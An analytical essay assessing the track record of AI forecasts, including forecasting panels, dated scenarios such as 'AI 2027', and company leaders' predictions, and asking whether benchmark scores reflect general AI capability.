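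In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. This would make even the earliest of the three dates look late, although parity isn't the same as winning. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes what the scores show. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price, so a program could score well by copying it. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 human and AI forecasters with results by August 11 had done worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came close.

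This is consistent with the claim of parity, because the superforecasters hadn't reliably beaten the market price either. But if both mostly match the market, we can't tell from these questions which of them forecasts better without a market price.

### Why were so many forecasts too low?

Both the climate questions and some AI forecasts count against the simple explanation that forecasters are cautious and expect too little change of any kind. On the climate questions, the same people expected too much change. On AI, Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. After o3 came out, 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, with the middle half of the distribution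 between 52% and 78.5%. The result was 40.7%, well below that range.

Who is recruited probably affects forecasting accuracy. AI Digest's respondents may have done well because nearly all of them followed AI closely. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Most superforecasters, by contrast, earned the title in a tournament on geopolitics, where assuming that little will change is often sensible. AI Digest's respondents also tended to have short timelines, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machine intelligence would have extremely bad consequences. Short timelines are a less likely explanation for their accuracy, because if they had helped, the minority with longer timelines should have done worse.

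Superforecasters also seem to be learning. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's impact in 2040 by 0.39 on a ten-level scale, about twice as much as the experts did. Their median forecast for when AI would reach an 8-hour time horizon at 80% reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

Some of the best-informed people don't take part. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament wrote under Steinhardt's article that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. He owed OpenAI confidentiality, so he was right to abstain, but such absences mean that a public forecast can be out of date on the day it is made, even if every contributor reasons well.

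Several of the largest errors occurred because forecasters did not extrapolate trends. Epoch AI found that many respondents forecasting Cybench scores had written about how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending its trend. Some had also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. The LEAP panelists' time-horizon forecasts, however, are consistent with extending an old trend.

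Extrapolating from earlier MATH scores couldn't have predicted Minerva's score, because they had barely moved. A forecaster in 2021 could only have looked at how quickly scores on other new benchmarks had risen from a similar level. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One example chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, but it shows why a forecast for a new benchmark should have a long upper tail.

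Forecast accuracy seems to depend most on when new methods appear. Minerva came out after the 2021 forecasts and showed that they were far too low. Most of the AI Digest respondents knew about o3 before they answered, and progress over the following year roughly matched their expectations. Those who answered a few weeks earlier, without knowing about o3, gave forecasts for FrontierMath that were much too low. A forecaster can allow for another such jump, but doing so every time can make forecasts too high. Epoch AI's analyst had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, partly because he had put too much weight on the jump from o3.

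## How have dated scenarios and company leaders' predictions fared?

Scenario writers and the heads of AI companies reach far more people than forecasting panels, but they usually give dates without probabilities. Graders therefore can't compute Brier scores, so they count hits and misses or estimate how far events have fallen behind the predicted schedule.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote his best guess for 2022, treated it as fact to guess what would follow in 2023, and so on. He told Collier in an interview (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026) that the method had worked better than he expected.

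In Kokotajlo's story, companies spend over $100 million to train a model in 2023 and soon earn it back. By 2025, developers have lost interest in making models bigger and instead have them work for longer in "bureaucracies", now called agent frameworks, in which several copies divide up a job and check one another. For 2026, he predicted useful AI assistants, hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users and no visible effect on economic growth. He underestimated the number of users, but the rest has held up well.

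He wrongly predicted that chip factories would end the chip shortage in 2024 and that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split Americans into political camps with separate versions of the internet. He also expected language models to become agents by learning to play games such as Diplomacy, but companies mostly trained them on programming, mathematics and web research. Some events came earlier than in his story. As Astral Codex Ten noted, the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024, and AI mastered Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025.

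*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the story's statements and found 19 totally correct. The share that were totally correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Some statements were also very vague. For example, the grader thought the prediction that hype "begins to fade" in 2024 was one of the story's worst misses, while a reader thought it was "completely on the money".

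This is still an impressive record for a story written in 2021. But people remember it partly because it did well, and many forgotten scenarios from that year probably did worse. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's method because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was about 65% of the pace in the scenario, an average of very different results.

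| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

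The project's model implied one curve for the time horizon, but the project drew a different one by mistake. The grade for the model itself is 1.04, which is based on the curve it implied. Readers in 2025 saw the mistaken curve, so 0.66 is a better grade for what the project told the public.

The weakest result was for uplift, the speedup that AI gives to AI research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level and argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, which are poor measures of real-world ability. This objection is serious because the rest of the scenario depends on uplift. But revenue is also a real-world measure, and it has grown faster than predicted. According to Todd, the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

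The project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants in 2025 but few people would use them, while programmers would adopt coding agents quickly. Some predictions were too easy to show much forecasting skill. For example, the project admitted that its description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out.

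The AI Futures Project's August 2026 grade was 70% to 90%. It used 75% for its projections, which would put the arrival of an Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60%, the arrival would be in early 2028. The project was pleased with the scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", but considered the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", less accurate. In that chapter the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this. The scenario has China's best models about six months behind, close to the actual gap of seven months. The largest error concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the project had chosen. The project wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey, but it kept the result.

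Time horizons were on the scenario's schedule in February, but they will finish 2026 far behind it unless METR's newer and longer tasks give far higher figures. On the project's central curve, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. METR's figure in May was 3.1 hours, more than five doublings short. Even Todd's forecast of six hours by December would be more than four doublings short.

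Outside opinions are mostly favorable but not very independent. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on the project's own figure of 70% to 90%. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written by forecasters who had expected slower progress in 2025, lists an "unnerving number" of parallels between the scenario and real events. In the scenario, a model becomes a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and in January 2027 the leading company keeps its newest model from the public. In April 2026, nine months earlier than in the scenario, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers, and gave only about 40 organizations access.

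Other parallels are looser. FutureSearch compares the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic with a line in the scenario about sidelining people sympathetic to AI safety within a company. Anyone who looks through a long story for matches will find some, and FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details were right. The update's author moved his own date for a superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

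The *AI 2027* team did not expect to get every detail right. Lifland told AXRP host Daniel Filan that they tried to choose the most likely option for the main developments, but then had to fill in specifics they thought improbable. They put the chance of AI developing the goals described in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. Even a scenario with only 20 independent details, each 80% likely, would have about a 1% chance of being entirely correct.

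### The authors' changing dates

While graders measured the scenario's pace, its authors kept revising their own forecasts. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A dash means the project's updates give no comparable figure.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
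| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

During 2025 Lifland pushed his median forecast for AGI four years further out. According to the AI Futures Project, he did so because of corrections to the timelines model, a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and early results from a new model. In 2026 both forecasters shifted back toward earlier dates. Besides faster growth in time horizons, the AI Futures Project cited the popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release. The project also gave a little weight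 to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI research would be automated even sooner.

Some reversals are to be expected, because a forecaster who could tell which way her next revision would go should make it now. But moving a forecast two years later and then two years earlier within about sixteen months suggests that the forecasters give a lot of weight to the most recent models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a similar reversal, in which a video explained why experts' timelines had lengthened, but the same experts were shortening them by the time it came out. Agreement among forecasters adds little evidence when many of them are responding to the same few models.

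The August dates also aren't quite comparable with earlier ones. The project's forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this and others apparently hadn't, so part of the latest shift may come from the change in assumptions.

In 2021, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060. By January 2026 their forecasts were about four years apart, and nearly all of the change came from Lifland moving his date earlier. Kokotajlo's dates have stayed between 2027 and 2030 since late 2020, whereas I. J. Good pushed his dates back by more years than had passed between his forecasts.

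### *Situational Awareness* and yearly predictions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also put AGI in 2027. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by then. He extrapolated a roughly tenfold yearly gain in effective compute, with more computing power and better algorithms contributing equally on a logarithmic scale.

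His central claim is still open, and so is his prediction that the US government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He was right that investment in AI would soar, and spending has exceeded his projections. His clearest mistake was expecting open models to fade as leading companies guarded their algorithms. In 2026 the best downloadable models, mostly Chinese, were only months behind. In his defense, the very best models have stayed proprietary, as he predicted, but much of his case for secrecy assumed that rivals would find it hard to catch up.

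His rough prediction that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026 looked far too high in March. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed that figure, though no single AI developer had.

Benaich's annual predictions provide a longer record. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025 were right (48%), 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Giving half credit for partly right predictions raises the success rate to 57%. The predictions didn't include probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48% is good. It would be excellent if the events had seemed 20% likely beforehand, but poor if they had seemed 80% likely.

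Benaich judged eight of the first 59 predictions partly right, but five of the latest ten. Half credit therefore matters more in the latest year, raising the score from 20% to 45%. He publishes a reason for every verdict and warns readers to be suspicious of the "partly right" ones.

Benaich thinks the failed predictions were mostly wrong about timing. In 2018 he predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. That didn't happen within a year, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. With half credit for partly correct predictions, he has scored 75% on companies' products and behavior and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. But the last two categories have only four predictions each, so one more success in either would have raised its score to 63%.

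### Amodei's 90% of code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known short-term prediction by a company leader. In March 2025, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure.

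The deadline for 90% was therefore September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed. *2025 in AI predictions* concludes that Amodei was "probably wrong", although the true share may have been high. Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concludes that the prediction was probably false in a straightforward sense even there, and that his offhand statements on such matters don't deserve much trust.

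A year later the claim did come true at Anthropic. The company reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). That was 18 months after Amodei spoke, though the share may have passed 90% earlier. But Amodei had said "the code", without limiting the claim to Anthropic, and a figure from a company that makes coding agents doesn't show how much code AI writes elsewhere.

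The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to how much AI helps. Redwood Research noted that in autumn 2025 Claude was probably writing most of Anthropic's committed code, yet employees reported working only 20% to 40% faster.

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman set a milestone that the company could largely control. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

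OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that it had met the first goal, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026). The company described the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim at a developer conference later that month, according to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026).

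The claim is believable on that definition, but the definition is lenient. It requires the system to complete some tasks lasting several days, without specifying how often it must succeed or how much help it may get. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. These figures don't refute the announcement, since a human intern who needed help with more than half of her half-day assignments could still be useful. But because success rates varied this much and the definition set no threshold, OpenAI could have declared the goal met somewhat earlier or later even if the technology had developed in exactly the same way.

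### Musk's AGI dates and Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, and Musk has since moved the date to the end of 2026. The Ledger also marks Altman's prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as missed. That verdict is less secure, because the AI Futures Project, reviewing the same year, thought *AI 2027* had been fairly accurate in describing coding agents that "function more like employees".

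Only one of the Ledger's five settled predictions came true, but the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so they aren't a fair sample of what company leaders say. Its tests also don't always match the wording of the prediction. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. The Ledger marks him wrong because the number of radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether deep learning or radiologists read scans better.

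Anthropic has made the most important open prediction. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a remote worker does, and work alone on tasks that take weeks. Redwood Research turned this into a three-part test: automating AI research, automating remote scientific work at nearly any company, and automating the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

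Redwood had to guess how confident Anthropic was and chose 50%. That same March, Amodei said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident of much the same achievement, but within "another two years, three years, maybe four years", which allows until 2029. A failure in July 2027 would therefore count much more against Anthropic's written prediction than against Amodei's spoken one.

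Redwood sketched what would have to happen on the way to powerful AI in March 2027, so that the forecast could be checked earlier. Research engineers would have to work almost three times as fast with AI by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made them four times as fast at coding, which would put the company well ahead of this schedule. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was two times, which would put it behind.

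Redwood gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, mainly because that would require progress much faster than the trend. But the trend it assumed has already proved too slow. Redwood extrapolated an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview passed three hours in the spring. The 6% therefore looks somewhat low in hindsight, though a three-hour time horizon is still far short of what automating a research laboratory would require.

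### Does "six months" mean six to eighteen?

Todd advises assuming that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. He thinks they have been only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else has been too pessimistic. The table compares the leaders' deadlines with what happened.

| Prediction | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: research intern | 11 months | Declared met after about 10 |
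| Amodei: 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | At most 18 months, at Anthropic |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | 12 months | Disputed |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | Almost 2 years | Missed |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | About 2 years | Open |

The first two results fit the rule, but Amodei's barely does, and only if one counts from the later end of his range and lets Anthropic's code stand in for everyone's. The rule has also had little chance to fail, because Todd reviewed 18 months of progress, and any prediction from that period that has already come true must have done so within 18 months.

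It is also unclear how to apply the rule to longer forecasts. If milestones take up to three times as long as leaders predict, Anthropic's powerful AI could arrive as late as 2031 and OpenAI's automated researcher as late as 2033. If they arrive up to a year late, however long the forecast, the latest dates are early 2028 and March 2029. The two successes had short deadlines, so they don't show which reading is right.

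Amodei allows himself a similar margin. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but almost any miss on a forecast of three to six months would fall within it.

### Incentives and self-grading

*The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's March 2025 article, opens with the views of company heads. One reader objected to this because company heads are "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines. The incentive is real, but we can't infer from it how large their errors are. Over the past two years, company leaders' optimism about mathematics and revenue has misled people less than most experts' caution.

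Self-grading is also a problem for scenario writers, but they have handled it differently from company leaders. The AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet of its estimates, gave itself a poor mark for uplift even though it thought the mark was arguably unfair, and reported that its graph was wrong. Amodei declared his prediction true when the evidence suggested otherwise. OpenAI set a goal, worked toward it, described what reaching it meant, and announced that it had succeeded. It will presumably also judge whether it has met its March 2028 goal for an automated researcher.

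Redwood wanted Anthropic to publish predictions for the months before powerful AI was due, so that outsiders could notice early if the company was right. Redwood knew of no such predictions apart from Amodei's remarks about code.

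## Does crossing a benchmark threshold show general capability?

Most interim predictions about AI concern test scores, so they are useful only if a high score shows ability beyond the test. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability people think it measures. A driving test has good construct validity if the people who pass it drive well on ordinary roads. For AI, a high score on one benchmark is good evidence of high scores on others, fair evidence of skill at work a computer can check, and much weaker evidence that a system could do a person's job.

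### One number behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues used this pattern to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when the tasks in a benchmark are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

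On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 18% and GPT-5 84%. Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 known scores. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests together.

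A single capability score per model explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. The average R² (the share of the variation that the equation explains) was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the few underlying quantities that best summarize nearly the same data, and found that two of them explain most of the variance. The one that explains more of it roughly matches the capability score.

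The capability score also tracks METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation on about 60% of the models with a measured horizon and got an R² of 0.85 on the rest. The median R² for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate than using its scores, even though both measures concern software. This may be partly chance, because there were so few models. Still, an index of many benchmarks is a better guide than any single threshold to whether AI in general is on schedule.

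### Why a common factor need not mean general ability

People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and many psychologists take this as evidence of a general ability. The same inference is weaker for AI because the models in the data came out over several years, so scores on different benchmarks could correlate simply because newer models do better on each. Similarly, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged four to 16 because both rise with age, even though being taller doesn't improve a child's vocabulary.

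Suppose that two AI skills have nothing to do with each other, but companies improve both every year. Let V be the variance in each skill that comes from release dates, and v the variance that comes from everything else. Across all models, the correlation between the skills is

V / (V + v)

If V is four times v, the correlation is 0.8. Yet among models released on the same day, a model's score on one skill would not help predict its score on the other. The R² of 0.85 for time horizons has the same weakness, since Ho and colleagues picked their test models at random from the same years as the other models.

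Comparing models of similar overall ability is more informative because it shows how they specialize. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Burnham's second quantity, which he named "Claudiness," reflects strong coding combined with poor vision and mathematics.

The common factor could still reflect general improvement. A model that follows instructions more carefully and detects more of its own mistakes should do better on almost any test. But results could also rise together because companies are working on everything they measure at once, and benchmark scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

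Tasks that benchmarks rarely cover are a better test of general capability. In January 2026 METR noted that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR found similar growth rates across fields, so the gap looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier. If horizons in both software and visual computer use doubled every four months, visual computer use would reach today's software level in 21 to 27 months, so a forecast that treats the two as one milestone would be wrong by about two years.

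Nobody knows how much ability a given gain in score represents, either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of equal size, the way the Celsius scale does. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it can't show how much better. So a system whose score is 90% of the way to a threshold may still have most of the difficulty ahead of it, or very little.

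### Training toward the test

Companies know which benchmarks their customers and investors will look at. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a new model, and some people in the industry have the job of raising scores on it. If practice at repairing open-source software makes a model better at repairing software in general, its score and its ability rise together. But the score is misleading if practice helps the model more on the test than in the work the test represents.

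Small tests are the easiest to influence. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay written after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, points out that METR's suite then had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most. A company could train its model on prompts about machine learning and cybersecurity, and solving one or two more tasks would raise the model's measured time horizon considerably. METR has since enlarged the suite, but long tasks remain scarce because they are expensive to make and to time.

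METR met a related difficulty when it studied Anthropic in autumn 2026. Scores on Anthropic's own index, a version of Epoch AI's index based on Ho and colleagues' method, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure was only 1.4 when every developer's models were included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the second is right, equal scores represent different abilities at different companies. METR's headline estimate, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, also covered only well-specified tasks.

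Leaked answers inflate scores more directly. If a model has memorized the answers to a share c of the questions, and can solve a share s of the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c) × s

If a fifth of a benchmark's answers leaked, a model that could really solve 5% of the problems would score 24%, while one that could solve 90% would score 92%. Leaks therefore distort low thresholds on new, hard benchmarks much more than thresholds near saturation. Leaks are also hard for outsiders to detect, so test makers focus on preventing them. METR keeps some of its tasks private and tests open models on them only through hosting companies that retain no data.

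### The judgment gap

Benchmark designers like tasks that a program can grade, because expert grading is slow and expensive, and experts disagree. AI companies like the same tasks for reinforcement learning, because they can train a model on them millions of times without a human grader. Researchers therefore measure AI mostly on the kind of work that companies can most easily train it to do. Newsroom America cites choosing a research direction as an example of work that suits neither benchmarks nor reinforcement learning, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

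Designers also choose tasks by difficulty. METR says it and most other benchmark developers mainly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. A benchmark built that way will probably saturate within a few years even if AI makes no progress on harder work, so saturation alone is weak evidence that AI is running out of things it can't do.

METR built RE-Bench specifically to measure the automation of AI research, but Epoch AI concludes that a high score doesn't imply that AI research can be automated. The benchmark's seven tasks have quick feedback, and a person rarely has to work on several at once. Epoch AI contrasts this with real research, which involves millions of lines of code.

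The best direct comparison comes from METR's November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues gave models both long checkable tasks and tasks that depend on judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the checkable tasks, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week. The models did much worse on the judgment tasks. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models fell short of human performance at scoring philosophical arguments.

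The gap may be closing. According to Newsroom America, METR rated evaluation designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR set its bar below usefulness, and Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar. A few verbal grades are also too little data to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters therefore have almost no trend data for the work most likely to hold AI back, although they have good data for the work it does best.

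METR saw the same contrast within a single model. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved. Even with 38 of its hardest tasks, METR couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A person who had worked through the 38 tasks would have learned which results matter from colleagues years earlier.

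AI companies divide their work along similar lines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that announced the research intern, says that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Averages and reliability

An average score doesn't show whether a system is dependable enough for a particular use, because some work needs only one success, while a single failure spoils other work. If AI has a 3% chance of solving each of 100 open problems, it has a 95% chance of solving at least one. But if a job has 20 steps, and AI gets each one right 95% of the time without noticing its errors, it completes the whole job correctly only 36% of the time.

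Occasional failures can matter even on easy questions. Suppose a model answers 97% of them correctly on a single try, and its errors fall at random. The chance that it gets the same question right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. If it instead always failed the same 3% of questions, it would get the other 97% right every time and have the same single-try score.

Someone who saw only the single-try score couldn't tell these two models apart and might think both almost never failed. Most published thresholds use single-try scores.

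Failures also differ from model to model. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score in 2025 was 80.9%, but 87% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the many models that Epoch AI had run. A company that can try several models will therefore get more done than any one model's score suggests, provided it can check which results are correct.

### Evidence from real work

According to OpenAI figures reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company's agents in daily use completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

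That is fast improvement, but METR's results on software tasks would suggest much higher rates. If finishing a week's work means a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, METR's logistic curve with a slope b between 0.6 and 1 gives an 83% to 93% chance of success on a three-hour task, about twice what OpenAI reported.

Some of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI presumably had its own researchers in mind. If a job that takes an insider three hours would take a newcomer 15, the curve gives 64% to 73%, still well above 46%. Some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible, and nobody has published how many. Much of the rest is probably due to the messiness of real work. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

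The type of task matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents did 54 percentage points better at monitoring training runs than at writing code that serves models, compared with a gap of 11 points between the two length bands. Similarly, OpenAI had earlier found that the price of a job didn't correlate with a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. METR had expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and couldn't explain the result.

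OpenAI's figures also suggest that average success can rise without much gain in reliability. Fitting METR's curve to the two length bands gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band. But Naam, using OpenAI's data, estimated an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes and also found slow growth. Progress toward a milestone would therefore seem much faster if it were set at 50% success than at 80%. Impossible tasks would produce the same pattern, since no improvement in AI could raise the success rate on them.

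An AI system can pass a test without producing work that someone would accept. Software benchmarks usually count a repair as successful if the project's tests pass, but the project's maintainers may still reject it because it is hard to read or lacks documentation. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

Productivity trials are a more practical test because they measure whether people get more done with AI than without it. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers 19% slower in METR's first trial. METR had measured a time horizon of 94 minutes that April, so a model could succeed at hour-long tasks in a test and still slow down experts who knew their own code. The trial result is now old and may not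 hold for the agents of late 2026.

METR's follow-up pointed to a modest speedup, but METR thought the figure was too low. Besides the problem of who was willing to take part, METR (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task. Suppose a developer who used to finish one task in an hour now runs five agents on five tasks and finishes them all in three hours. Each task takes three times as long as before, but she gets 67% more work done per hour.

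Other field evidence shows AI spreading faster than forecasters expected. Most members of the LEAP panel thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%, according to Todd. As he and most other forecasters had predicted, large effects on employment and economic output hadn't appeared by October 2026.

Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought that the AI Digest survey largely supported this, except on revenue, which grew faster than either side had expected. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI can replace a worker, because a company may pay a great deal for a tool that does a quarter of a programmer's job very fast.

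### The test case of mathematics

The best score on FrontierMath had reached 94% by September 2026, and within weeks AI had solved famous open problems, a hard test of real mathematical ability. Someone who had treated the benchmark score as evidence of that ability would have made a better forecast than Todd, who had expected new insights to lag further behind benchmark scores.

The model's ability extended beyond the type of problem in FrontierMath. It found a solution that nobody had found before, so leaked answers can't explain that result. This should worry anyone who dismisses each threshold that AI passes as not showing real capability. Critics had good reasons for doubt, since FrontierMath consists of problems with known answers that a program can check, and training toward it could have produced a model that was good only at such problems.

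But a benchmark should resemble the real work most closely in mathematics. Both start from a precise statement and require no eyesight or knowledge of an employer's habits. A computer can check a formal proof of a new theorem as well as an answer to a test question, so companies can train models on much the same work they later want them to do. Mathematicians can also tolerate a very high failure rate. In the test mentioned earlier, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 hard problems in its benchmark run, a 3% success rate that would be unacceptable in accounting.

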